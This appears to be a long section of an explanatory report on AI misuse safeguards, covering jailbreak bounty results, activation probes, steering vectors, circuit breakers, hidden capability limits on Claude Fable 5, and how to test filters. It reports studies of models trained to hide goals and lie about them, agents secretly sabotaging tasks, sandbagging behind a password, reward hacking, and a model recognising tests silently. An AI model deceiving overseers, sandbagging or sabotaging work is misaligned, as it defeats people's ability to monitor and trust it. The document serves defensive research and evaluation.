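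The researchers describe the last system as the most robust they tested. It has the lowest rate, but one failure in 198 thousand queries is very little evidence. The table's Poisson intervals treat failures as rare, independent events. With one failure observed, the expected number for a campaign of that size could plausibly be anything from 0.025 to 5.57, or about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries. That range includes the oldest system's rate of 0.0187 per thousand.

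The oldest system would have averaged 3.7 failures in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of having one or none. Even with no failures, the upper end of the interval would have been 0.0186, barely low enough to settle the question.

The evidence is somewhat better for reading prompts and replies together, the change that all three newer systems share. Those three systems had 8 failures in 993,000 queries combined. If all four systems were equally robust, the oldest would have had 13 or more of the 21 failures a little under 5% of the time. But failures aren't fully independent, because one skilled attacker may cause several related ones, so these calculations understate the uncertainty.

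The conditions also changed between campaigns. The first three rows of costs and refusals all come from older guarded models than the last row, and different models may refuse different attacks by themselves. The researchers think this mattered little when they moved from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, since earlier work had found that the classifiers mostly determine how robust the system is. For the last two systems, they also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and grading criteria to practise with, and stopped charging credits for queries. The maximum reward rose to $35,000, while partly successful jailbreaks earned less than before.

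The net effect of these changes on the results is hard to judge. Practice questions should help attackers. Free queries may lead them to send more casual attempts, which lowers the failure rate per query even if the system is no stronger. Lower rewards for partial success may discourage people from reporting a jailbreak that works on six questions.

Universal jailbreaks, which worked on all eight questions, are the most worrying. Participants found four against the oldest system, after a self-reported average of 27 hours, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the two cascades, but experts outside the bounty programme found some against the cascade of text classifiers, with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty with no winners therefore doesn't prove that a system has no universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours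 on the final system and found one high-risk failure, which took 30 hours.

These results support using the probe to cut costs, since the cheaper system showed no sign of being weaker, but they are too few to show that it is stronger.

### Does the probe catch different attacks?

Anthropic's tests on stored attacks provide more direct evidence. The researchers ranked the attacks by each classifier's score and measured how closely the rankings agreed. The two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's ranking agreed with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's. This helps to explain why the probe works well in combination with a text classifier, since a second classifier is most useful when it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes.

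Anthropic concludes from this that the probe and the text classifier each seem to pick up things the other can't. But the probe uses the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than Haiku 4.5, so it may do well on some attacks because a more capable model has processed them. In that case, a large enough text classifier would find the same information in the text. A fairer test would combine the Haiku 4.5 classifier with a text classifier built from Sonnet 4. The researchers had one, which they used to label the probe's training data, but their published comparison of combinations doesn't include it. It would also have been far too expensive to run on all traffic, so the probe is valuable to an operator even if a larger text classifier could catch the same attacks.

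Anthropic also argues that attackers will find a model's internal representations much harder to manipulate than its output. The Gemini study gives a reason to doubt this, since its selected probe missed about twice as many rewritten attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

A probe that outperforms a language model reading the same text may still be using only information that is in the text. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* introduces nine tasks on analysing a model's written reasoning, for example to predict what the model will do next. Language models and human reviewers often did no better than chance. Probes often did better on new data, according to *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, a post about the same work. So did a method that only counts how often words appear. Word counts come only from the text, so in those cases the text contained the information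 and the language model failed to use it. An operator that wants to know what a probe adds should therefore compare it with a trained text classifier as well as a prompted one.

More complicated probes don't seem to detect harmful prompts much better than linear ones. Oldfield and colleagues built a cascade that uses only activations. It starts with a linear probe and, if the result is uncertain, adds terms that multiply activations together, first in pairs and then in larger groups. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful prompts caught. Across four open-weight models, the version with all the terms scored between 0.04 and 1.35 points higher than the linear probe, with about 257 times as many parameters.

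The choice of test data made a much larger difference. On Gemma 3 27B, the linear probe scored 97.8 on held-out examples from the training set and 88.0 on the separate test set. All the terms in this cascade use the same average over the prompt's tokens, so the later terms can't detect a short harmful passage that the average obscures. A text classifier as the second stage doesn't have that limitation, and Oldfield and colleagues suggest that an operator could add one at the end.

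### When two models give the same answer

Probes have a clearer advantage when the question is about the model rather than the request. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, some of which contained statements that the model had reason to know were false. They then tested the probes on versions of an open-weight model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. In one comparison, two versions gave the same denial about the same goal, but only one was lying. A probe told the two sets of denials apart with an AUC of 0.995.

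No text classifier could do this from the denial alone, since the words are the same, so the result shows that activations can contain information that the visible text lacks. The probes were less reliable on some other models. Across eight models with hidden goals, the probes' AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five, slightly above 0.8 on two, and 0.63 on one. One of the eight recommended a particular cloud provider to business customers but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught its false denials to business customers and almost never flagged the same denials to free users, perhaps because the hidden goal wasn't active in those conversations.

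This may not require full access to the activations. The researchers also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This measure had a median AUC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe. A customer could try the same thing through any API that returns log-probabilities.

A lie-detection contest in July 2026 also showed a modest benefit from internal access. EleutherAI, a research group that competed against 18 other teams, reached a mean AUC of 0.926 using only conversations and a small separate judge model, and 0.945 with access to the suspect model's internals. The winning team scored about 0.95 and 0.97, respectively. EleutherAI's result improved in five of the six combinations of model and dataset and worsened in the sixth. Much of its extra signal again came from output probabilities, because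 the team used its one activation probe only on conversations with tool use and no facts to check.

The team had good reason to limit the probe's influence. When it tested five linear probes on a wide range of deception datasets, each probe gave lies lower scores than honest answers on at least one dataset. A probe like that could make a good text classifier worse if it had 55% of the weight.

EleutherAI also found that judge models can sometimes infer what another model knows from the question alone. The team collected 60 trivia questions that one model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply saying that the model didn't know the answer. Judge models detected the false replies with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently because different models can often answer the same questions. Most of the contest's lies concerned general knowledge, which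 probably made the text-only methods look stronger. A judge has no such clue when looking for a hidden goal that someone has trained into one particular model.

### Watching agents for sabotage

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on AI agents that had secret instructions to complete a harmful side task during ordinary work. After each action, the software added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and the probe compared the activations for the answers "Yes" and "No". In one set of tests, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987 and the best text monitor had 0.977. In another set, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

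These seemingly small differences matter more at strict thresholds. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the agent's steps after the sabotage began than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model. But 1% per step is high for an agent that works for a long time. If false alarms were independent, a harmless job with 50 steps would have a 39% chance of causing at least one.

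The comparison also gives the probe an advantage. The text monitors couldn't read the agent's system prompt or its reasoning, because the researchers wanted to know what would happen if written reasoning stopped being informative. The agent had received the instructions for the side task, which can affect its activations, so some of the probe's lead may come from text that the monitors weren't allowed to read. That can't explain the whole lead, since the probe also had to tell the agent's harmful steps from its earlier harmless ones.

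Monitors that used commercial APIs, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did worse than the best open-weight monitors because the providers blocked so many of their requests. A company that wants to check dangerous-looking conversations may therefore need a text monitor that it runs itself, even if it never uses a probe.

Earlier results are mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite studies, including Parrack et al. (2025), in which probes did at least as well as text monitors. They also cite one study in which access to internals didn't help an AI agent audit other models, and another in which probes failed to detect the same kind of hidden goals. They attribute their own better results to more varied training data and to probes that combine many layers and tokens.

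In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting models, similarly reports that its probes catch cases of reward hacking that language models reading the chain of thought miss. The company found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three open-weight models on three common tests for agents. But catching extra cases doesn't show that a probe is better overall, because the language model may also catch cases that the probe misses. A buyer should ask how many cases each method catches that the other misses, at the same false positive rate, and ask for a comparison with a small trained text model like the one by Belenky and colleagues.

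A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, but activations can also help people find problems they didn't know to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have kept much of the information. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this method to find cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but hadn't said so, and checked those cases with other methods. An operator that finds such a pattern can collect examples of it and train an ordinary probe to detect it in live traffic.

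## Changing the model's internal processing with steering and circuit breakers

Steering and circuit breakers change the model's activations, which changes the reply directly. A probe reads the activations without changing them, so its mistakes matter only if the operator acts on its score. If a probe wrongly flags a chemistry student's question, for example, the operator can run a second check before the student notices anything. Steering offers no such chance, because the student gets a refusal if it wrongly pushes the model towards refusing.

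An operator can turn steering on for one request and off for the next, while circuit breakers are part of the weights and apply to every request.

### Finding a direction and adding it

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) describes methods for reading and changing what a model represents internally. These methods use patterns across many activations rather than individual neurons. To find the pattern for honesty, for example, a researcher can run the same material through the model twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. Subtracting one set of activations from the other cancels most of what the two prompts share, such as their topic. The differences share a direction, the vector v. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough to find it.

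*PatchBench*, a 2026 comparison of ways to edit activations, includes a refusal vector built from pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair use the same harmless prompt, but the model refuses in one and complies in the other, so the difference in activations mostly reflects refusal.

Suppose a toy model has only two activations, and two such pairs give these results:

| Pair | With a refusal | With an answer | Difference |
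|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 6) | (1, 1) | (2, 5) |
| Second | (6, 4) | (2, 1) | (4, 3) |

The average difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives v = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. To read how strongly the model represents refusal in a new activation vector h, the researcher computes h·v, just as a linear probe does. To steer, the operator adds a multiple of v:

h' = h + αv

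where α sets the strength. If a harmful request produces h = (2, 1), the reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. With α = 5, the activations become (5, 5) and the reading rises to 7. If the toy model refuses whenever the reading is above 6, it now refuses this request.

But steering adds the same push to every request. A harmless question with activations (2, 0) has a reading of 1.2, which rises to 6.2, so the model refuses that too. With α lowered to 4.5, the harmful request would have a reading of 6.5 and the harmless one 5.7, so the model would refuse only the harmful one. In a real model, the readings of harmful and harmless requests overlap, so any strength that stops most harmful requests is likely to stop some harmless ones.

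The operator can weaken a trait such as flattery by subtracting the vector, or by removing the part of the activations that lies along it. These changes take very little compute. In a model with 8,000 activations per layer, adding a fixed vector takes about 8,000 multiplications and 8,000 additions per token at each steered layer.

Zou and colleagues found a stronger method that needs more computation. It calculates a new vector for each request by running the request with two contrasting prompts. They also trained adapters, which are small additions to the weights, to produce a similar effect. An operator can merge adapters into the model, so they add no computation when it runs. Circuit breakers also use adapters.

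A direction that accurately detects a trait may still be useless for controlling it, because it might track something that merely accompanies the trait. A probe, for example, can react to the word "emergency" rather than to an emergency. Zou and colleagues therefore treat a change in behaviour after steering as better evidence than accurate detection. When they steered a model toward honesty, its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose by 18.1 percentage points.

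### What else steering changes

Measurements from 2026 show that steering often affects more than its target. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested several interventions meant to make models safer. At the default strength, the main ones raised refusals by 10 to 18 percentage points on two sets of prompts that look harmful but aren't. Putting instructions in the prompt raised refusals somewhat less. The increase would probably be smaller on ordinary traffic, which has fewer such prompts.

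The models did about as well as before on general knowledge and school mathematics, but worse at programming and at calling software tools. An operator that checks only general knowledge could therefore miss the damage to a coding assistant. One version of the method avoided much of the loss in programming and tool calling.

Refusals can also change while scores on standard ability tests stay the same. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examines steering during fine-tuning, which is meant to keep a model from picking up an unwanted trait. Steering against hallucination (making things up) left general knowledge and coherence essentially unchanged in all three models. But it cut the success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, by 39 to 85 points, far more than it reduced hallucination. Steering against sycophancy had small effects on safety,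 which were good or bad depending on the model and the test.

The large change happened to make the model safer, but steering can also make a model less safe. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors meant to make models more compliant lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests in every model tested. A vector for producing JSON, a structured data format, also weakened refusals, but by less. A company could add a vector just to make replies easier for its software to parse and end up with a less safe product.

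In the toy model, this can happen if the vector for some useful trait is (−1, 0). That vector points partly away from refusal, so adding twice the vector lowers the refusal reading by 1.2. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found this pattern in real models. Attacks were more successful with vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction, such as one for sycophancy, and less successful with vectors that pointed towards it.

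The angle between two vectors seems useful for predicting effects on refusal, but it is a poor guide to side effects in general. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Similarity between the vectors explained at most 23% of these effects. In some cases, steering towards behaviour A strengthened B, while steering towards B weakened A. The angle is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference, which must come from how the later layers process the changed activations.

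The same researchers developed a way to predict a vector's side effects before using it. These predictions can help an operator choose what to test first. The operator should still measure how often the model refuses both harmful and harmless requests after adding any vector, even one unrelated to safety.

Steering only where needed can reduce the harm to ordinary users. An operator could steer only after a probe flags a request, which limits the side effects to flagged traffic. *AlphaSteer* (2025) builds the condition into the steering itself by learning a push that depends on the activations and is close to zero for harmless prompts. In the toy model, the push could be the second activation multiplied by v. A harmless question at (2, 0) would then get no push, while a harmful request at (1, 4) would get a push of 4v.

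In *AlphaSteer*'s examples, the steered model refused a jailbreak that had worked on the unsteered model and handled an ordinary request as before. The method needs harmless examples that resemble real traffic. If a hospital's questions about lethal doses produce activations unlike any in the sample, steering may still push the model towards refusing them.

Keeping α small also limits side effects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, describes using steering to study whether a version of the model behaved differently when it represented its work as something that would be graded. Researchers built vectors from short prompts about writing code, with and without a mention of grading. Because adding any vector might disturb a model somewhat, they also built a comparison vector from two sentences about a train arriving and leaving.

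The researchers kept the steering weak enough that the loss of quality was negligible. Steering against grader awareness still reduced certain habits, such as presenting minor decisions as judgement calls. But stopping a determined user from getting a harmful answer is harder than changing a stylistic habit, so a safeguard may need steering strong enough to reduce quality.

### How circuit-breaker training works

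Steering towards refusal is meant to make the model decline a request. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) instead trained models so that the internal states behind a harmful reply no longer lead to a usable one. Their main technique is called representation rerouting.

The researchers start with two copies of a model. They freeze one and add trainable adapters to the other. They then prepare two sets of training data:

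- The circuit-breaker set contains harmful text that should trigger the breaker.
- The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that look harmful, which the model should handle as before.

The training data needs extra preparation if the model already refuses well. When harmful requests are paired with harmful replies, the model's internal representations might reflect refusal instead of the harmful content. The researchers therefore removed the requests and kept only the replies. For Llama 3, they also added examples of refusals to the retain set to keep training from damaging the model's existing ability to refuse.

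At each training step, both copies process examples from both sets, and the software compares their activations at chosen layers. For harmful text, the loss is

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity between old and new activations)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the original activations for a harmful passage are (3, 4). If training changes them to (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, so the loss is still high. If it changes them to (4, −3), the similarity and the loss are both 0. The loss stays at 0 for larger angles, so it doesn't push the activations past a right angle. This is sensible because an exactly opposite vector would carry the same information with its sign reversed.

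For harmless text, training tries to keep the activations where they were:

retain loss = distance between old and new activations

The retain loss would be 5 if the activations for a harmless question moved from (2, 1) to (5, 5), and 0 if they didn't move.

The total loss combines the two, with weights that change during training. At step t of T steps:

total loss = k(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + k(t/2T) × retain loss

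where k is a constant.

| Point in training | Weight on rerouting | Weight on retaining |
|---|---|---|
| Start | k | 0 |
| Halfway | 0.75k | 0.25k |
| End | 0.5k | 0.5k |

At the start, the two copies are identical, so the retain loss is 0 whatever its weight, while the rerouting loss is at its maximum and has the most influence. As the adapters change, they can also disturb how the model processes harmless text, and the growing weight on the retain loss counteracts this.

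After training, the harmful content is no longer represented in the direction that the later layers learned to use. When the model begins a harmful reply, the text tends to become incoherent. The researchers saw this change in a Llama 3 model whose circuit breaker they had trained on layers 10 and 20. For one harmful test passage, its activations began to differ sharply from the original model's at layer 10.

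### Tests of the first circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers to two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They tested the models on HarmBench with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, ranging from handwritten jailbreaks and translated requests to attacks that need access to the model's internals. They did not train the circuit breakers on these attacks.

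| | Mistral, refusal training | Mistral, adversarial training | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3, refusal training | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with plain harmful requests | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Average compliance over all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Compliance in the worst test | 95.0% | 68.7% | 23.3% | 91.2% | 9.6% |
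| Conversation score (MT-Bench) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Knowledge and reasoning score (Open LLM) | 65.4 | 61.2 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| Refusals of ordinary conversations (WildChat) | 2.0% | Not reported | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

Circuit breakers reduced average compliance with harmful requests by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama 3, and lowered ability scores by less than 1%. Adversarial training did better than circuit breakers on translated requests and on the one attack it had used in training, but worse on the other eight tests. The adversarially trained model also had lower ability scores, though it had gone through a different training process, which may explain some of the gap.

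The worst test result is more informative than the average for an operator facing a skilled attacker, because the attacker will use whichever attack works best. The most effective attack on Mistral still succeeded almost a quarter of the time.

Circuit breakers also raised Llama 3's refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 4 percentage points, a drawback that the ability scores don't measure. When Anthropic tuned its first Constitutional Classifiers, it allowed an increase of only half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from the same collection. The two teams may have selected the conversations differently, but a company would probably find this version of Llama 3 too restrictive for a general chat product.

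The researchers compared circuit breakers with probes trained on the same data. The probes checked every token of a reply and stopped it if any token looked harmful. With thresholds set to cause about as many refusals of ordinary conversations, compliance over five tests was:

| | Refusal training only | With linear probe | With small neural network as probe | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
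| Mistral | 80.6% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

The probes achieved most of the improvement without changing the model. However, the attacks weren't aimed at the probes, so this comparison may be too favourable to them. An operator can use both methods by running a probe on a model with circuit breakers.

Circuit breakers also worked on a model that accepts images. They reduced compliance with harmful requests by 84% under an attack that altered the images, while the model's scores on two measures of ability stayed within 0.5% of the original's. In a test of 100 requests for harmful actions through software tools, circuit breakers cut compliance by more than 80% in the harder of two conditions.

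How well circuit breakers protect a model depends on the training data. In an experiment that trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, every model resisted requests in its own category well. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, gave more protection in other categories than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Developers therefore have to anticipate the kinds of harmful content, but not every jailbreak.

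### Compared with refusal training and filters

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Zou and colleagues argue that it leaves intact the internal states that lead to harmful output, so the model can still produce a harmful reply once a jailbreak gets past the refusal. A circuit breaker acts on those states however the user triggered them. A text filter leaves them unchanged and has to recognise the harm in the model's output.

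| | Refusal training | Circuit breakers | Text filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual result | A refusal | Incoherent text or a refusal | Whatever response the operator chooses |
| Added compute per request | None | None | The cost of running the filter |
| How to change the policy | Retrain the model | Retrain the model | Edit or retrain the filter |
| Record of a detection | None | None, unless a probe detects it | A score that the operator can log |

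A user who triggers a circuit breaker by accident gets incoherent text with no explanation. Zou and colleagues suggest using a probe to detect when the breaker activates, so that the system can stop the reply and display a message. The operator could also log these activations. Without the probe, the breaker could block repeated attempts from one account without the operator noticing.

Circuit breakers suit content that the model should never produce for anyone. They are less suitable for subjects like penetration testing, where the same answer is fine for one customer and dangerous for another. A filter can have different settings for different accounts, but with circuit breakers the operator would have to run a second version of the model for approved users. The 2024 tests also covered only single-turn conversations, so they provide little evidence about harm that builds up gradually.

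*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) later showed that attacks designed specifically against circuit breakers can succeed. The low compliance rates in the original ten tests are therefore not an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, August 2026) gives stronger evidence of resistance, though on the different problem of helping evaluators find abilities that a model hides during tests. The researchers used models trained to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. Their method recovered 99% of the hidden accuracy from an ordinary locked model. When they added circuit breakers to the lock, the same method made accuracy slightly worse, and none of the other methods they tried recovered more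 than 19%.

The model with circuit breakers still had the ability, and with the password it scored within 4 percentage points of the original. Le and colleagues describe the ability as "gated, not destroyed". They think their method failed because it makes one fixed change to the activations, while the circuit breaker reroutes them each time the model processes a token.

They also tested a model with circuit breakers that another team had released. When they counted only correct answers, the method seemed to recover 89% of the hidden accuracy. But the text was often incoherent, and the method recovered only 35% in a usable form. Researchers who test circuit breakers should therefore read complete replies, because the training is meant to disrupt them.

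### Fable 5's invisible limits

Operators can also change a model's internals to make it less useful without having it refuse. Anthropic did this in Fable 5 to limit help with developing frontier language models, including the design of AI chips and of systems for large training runs. The limits were hidden at first, but Anthropic soon made them visible.

Anthropic disclosed the policy in its system card but has since replaced the passage. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original, which lists "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of added weights, as circuit-breaker training does. The passage does not specify which methods Anthropic used on any particular request. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, also quotes Anthropic's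 estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The revised card confirms that the original safeguard changed the model's capabilities at runtime. Early prototypes are another example of an internal change with unintended effects. Anthropic reports that they caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model. The launched version did not increase those signs of distress compared with the model without the safeguard.

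Ready, who had trained a ranking model for a small travel app, objected that a customer who got a bad answer could no longer tell whether the model was confused, the problem had no solution, or a hidden restriction was active. The boundary of "frontier" work was also unclear to ordinary software companies, many of which now train their own small models.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself, so making the safeguard visible doesn't resolve their objection. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, quoted in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while holding others back.

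Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reports why Anthropic first made its limits invisible. A visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand repeated testing by users. Anthropic could target an invisible one more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner. When the company made the limits visible, a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

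This was a trade-off, but secrecy also hides the remaining false positives. Anthropic can improve the classifier using complaints from users who see a wrong block, but users who get a slightly worse answer probably won't know there is anything to report.

The apps now visibly switch models for flagged requests about frontier development, as they do for those about cybersecurity. On its main API, Anthropic blocks the request, and developers can choose to have a weaker model answer instead. A customer can then rephrase the request, accept the weaker model or go to another provider.

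It would have been very hard for customers to discover the original limits by testing. Suppose Fable 5 normally solved 60% of one kind of task and a hidden intervention lowered this to 50%. A customer would need about 390 attempts with the intervention and 390 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. But the customer couldn't turn the intervention off to collect the second set. Even if the customer measured a drop, an ordinary model update could be the cause.

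The operator doesn't have this problem, because its software applies the intervention and can record every use. The same software could add a field to the API's response that tells the customer when steering or another temporary change is active. The field would cost almost nothing to run, but it would give attackers the feedback that Anthropic originally wanted to withhold. Without the field, customers have to rely on what the operator chooses to disclose.

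## Testing a safeguard before relying on it

A developer can easily measure how well a safeguard handles examples it has already collected. It is harder to predict how the safeguard will handle new requests. Five steps help, and they work best in this order:

1. Set the threshold on harmless traffic.
2. Test on kinds of data that were absent from training.
3. Find out which layer did the blocking.
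4. Invite skilled attackers.
5. Repeat the tests after every change of model.

The threshold should be set first, because a detection rate means little without a false positive rate. Skilled attackers are expensive to hire, so they should start after cheaper tests have exposed the obvious faults.

The harmless traffic used to test a safeguard should come from the product itself. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts and tested them on sources missing from their training data. At a threshold of 0.5, the probes wrongly flagged 0.4% of a set of general questions but 17.4% of a collection of company emails. If an operator checked this threshold only on general questions, customers who paste in emails would trigger about 40 times as many false alarms as it expected. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cut the average false positive rate from 6.8% to 3.7%, but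 also the share of jailbreaks caught, from 71.2% to 59.5%.

### Withholding whole datasets

Developers usually test a classifier on examples they set aside before training. If those examples come from the same datasets as the training data, the classifier can do well by recognising which dataset each example came from. Suppose every email in those datasets is harmless and every role-playing prompt is malicious. The classifier may learn to tell emails from role-play, in which case it would get nearly every test example right but miss malicious emails.

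Fomin's data made this shortcut easy to learn. The data came from 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, leaving 17. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could label prompts from these 11 correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier could identify the dataset from the model's activations 89% of the time.

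To remove the shortcut, Fomin trained a probe on 16 datasets and tested it on the one left out, then repeated this until every dataset had been the test set once. For comparison, Fomin ran an ordinary test, which mixed all the datasets before splitting them into training and test examples.

| Model that supplied the activations | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, whole dataset withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
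| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama, the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs in the ordinary test, and in 88 of every 1,000 when the prompts came from a dataset withheld from training. The second figure combines scores from 17 separately trained probes whose scales may differ slightly, which may explain some of the increase. Accuracy on single datasets also fell, and it doesn't have this problem. Among the six datasets with official test sets, withholding the whole dataset from training lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on one and by 25.4 points on another, from 94.5% to 69.1%.

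The gap averaged 12.5 points even on five datasets that mixed harmless and malicious prompts, so datasets with only one kind of prompt can't fully explain it. Fomin also tried seven standard ways of making classifiers less dependent on their training sources, and none raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 points. A builder should base plans on the withheld score instead of expecting training to close the gap.

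API customers can use the same test on a text filter. A hospital might have attacks written by its staff, a public collection of jailbreaks and a set of synthetic prompts. It could train the filter on two of these and test it on the third. Kramár and colleagues did something similar for Gemini, testing on kinds of attack that were missing from training. Retraining a probe takes minutes, but retraining a large text classifier can be expensive, so its builder may have to run the test on only the two or three most distinctive sources. The result will still be too favourable if the sources resemble one another more than they resemble real traffic.

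### Which layer did the blocking

When a filter guards a model, either of them can refuse a request. Published results often give only the total, so a filter can get credit for the model's own refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the two separately. Their filter replaced each blocked reply with a fixed message, so they could count its blocks by looking for exact copies of that message. A language model then identified the other refusals. The filter's share is

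share = filter blocks / (filter blocks + model refusals)

They tested one text filter on two open-weight models that accept images, with 100 harmful prompts in each test:

| What the filter received | Filter blocks | Model refusals | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
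| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row can't happen in real use, because an attacker doesn't send the filter a plain copy of a disguised request. It can easily happen in an experiment if the test software stores only one version of each prompt and passes it to every part of the system. The researchers found this flaw in the original code for one defence and in four other published sets of test code. In their own test, the flaw made the filter look nearly perfect, with only 1% of attacks succeeding. When the filter received what the attacker sent, 25% to 48% succeeded.

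The first row shows a coverage problem. The text filter never receives the image, so changing its threshold can't help. A cautious model can hide this kind of gap. On one model, a filter that reads images and a filter that reads only text seemed similar, because the systems using them refused 100 and 91 times out of 100. But the image-reading filter produced 99 of its system's refusals, and the text filter produced none. On a less cautious model, 60% of the attacks succeeded without a filter. The image-reading filter cut this to 2%, while two text filters left it at 59% and 61%.

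A large share of the refusals still doesn't prove that a filter prevents much harm, because the model might have refused the same requests. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to a system and also checks what the model does without the filter:

| | Model alone would refuse | Model alone would answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Filter lets through | 140 | 60 | 200 |
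| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The system stops 940 of the 1,000 harmful requests, or 94%, and the filter catches 800 of those 940, or 85%. But the model would have refused 760 of those 800 without the filter, so adding the filter reduces the number of harmful answers from 100 to 60, or by 40%. The filter catches 84% of the requests that the model would refuse but only 40% of those it would answer, perhaps because the same disguises get past both the model and the filter.

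Some of the 760 overlapping blocks will start to prevent harm if the operator later switches to a model that refuses less. But a buyer who pays for the filter today should judge it by the 40%.

### Inviting attackers and testing again

Defences that pass fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapt, as Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 with twelve recent defences. A safeguard therefore needs testing by people who can study its responses and change their approach. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes paying outside researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in classifiers the company had not yet deployed publicly, which leaves time to fix what they find.

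The organiser should decide what counts as a failure before the attacks begin. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) recommend scoring the request and the reply separately, so that a dangerous request that gets a useless reply is a less serious finding than one that gets a working program. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. For cyber misuse, they advise testing the model as a coding agent that can write and run programs, and asking security experts to judge what it builds.

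A campaign with no successful attacks leaves a lot of uncertainty, as does the handful of failures in Anthropic's tests of Constitutional Classifiers++. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, and real attempts are rarely independent. A report on a campaign should therefore give the number of successful attacks, the number of attackers, the hours they spent and what they knew about the safeguard.

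A safeguard's test results may no longer hold after the operator changes the model. When Fomin left a dataset of prompt injections against agents out of the training data, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B detected 98.9% of them, while a probe trained in the same way on Qwen 3.5 2B detected none. A text filter that checks only prompts will block the same ones after the change, but the new model may answer more of the requests that get through. A filter that checks replies will receive different ones. The operator should keep its test prompts and harmless traffic to run the same tests on the old and new systems.

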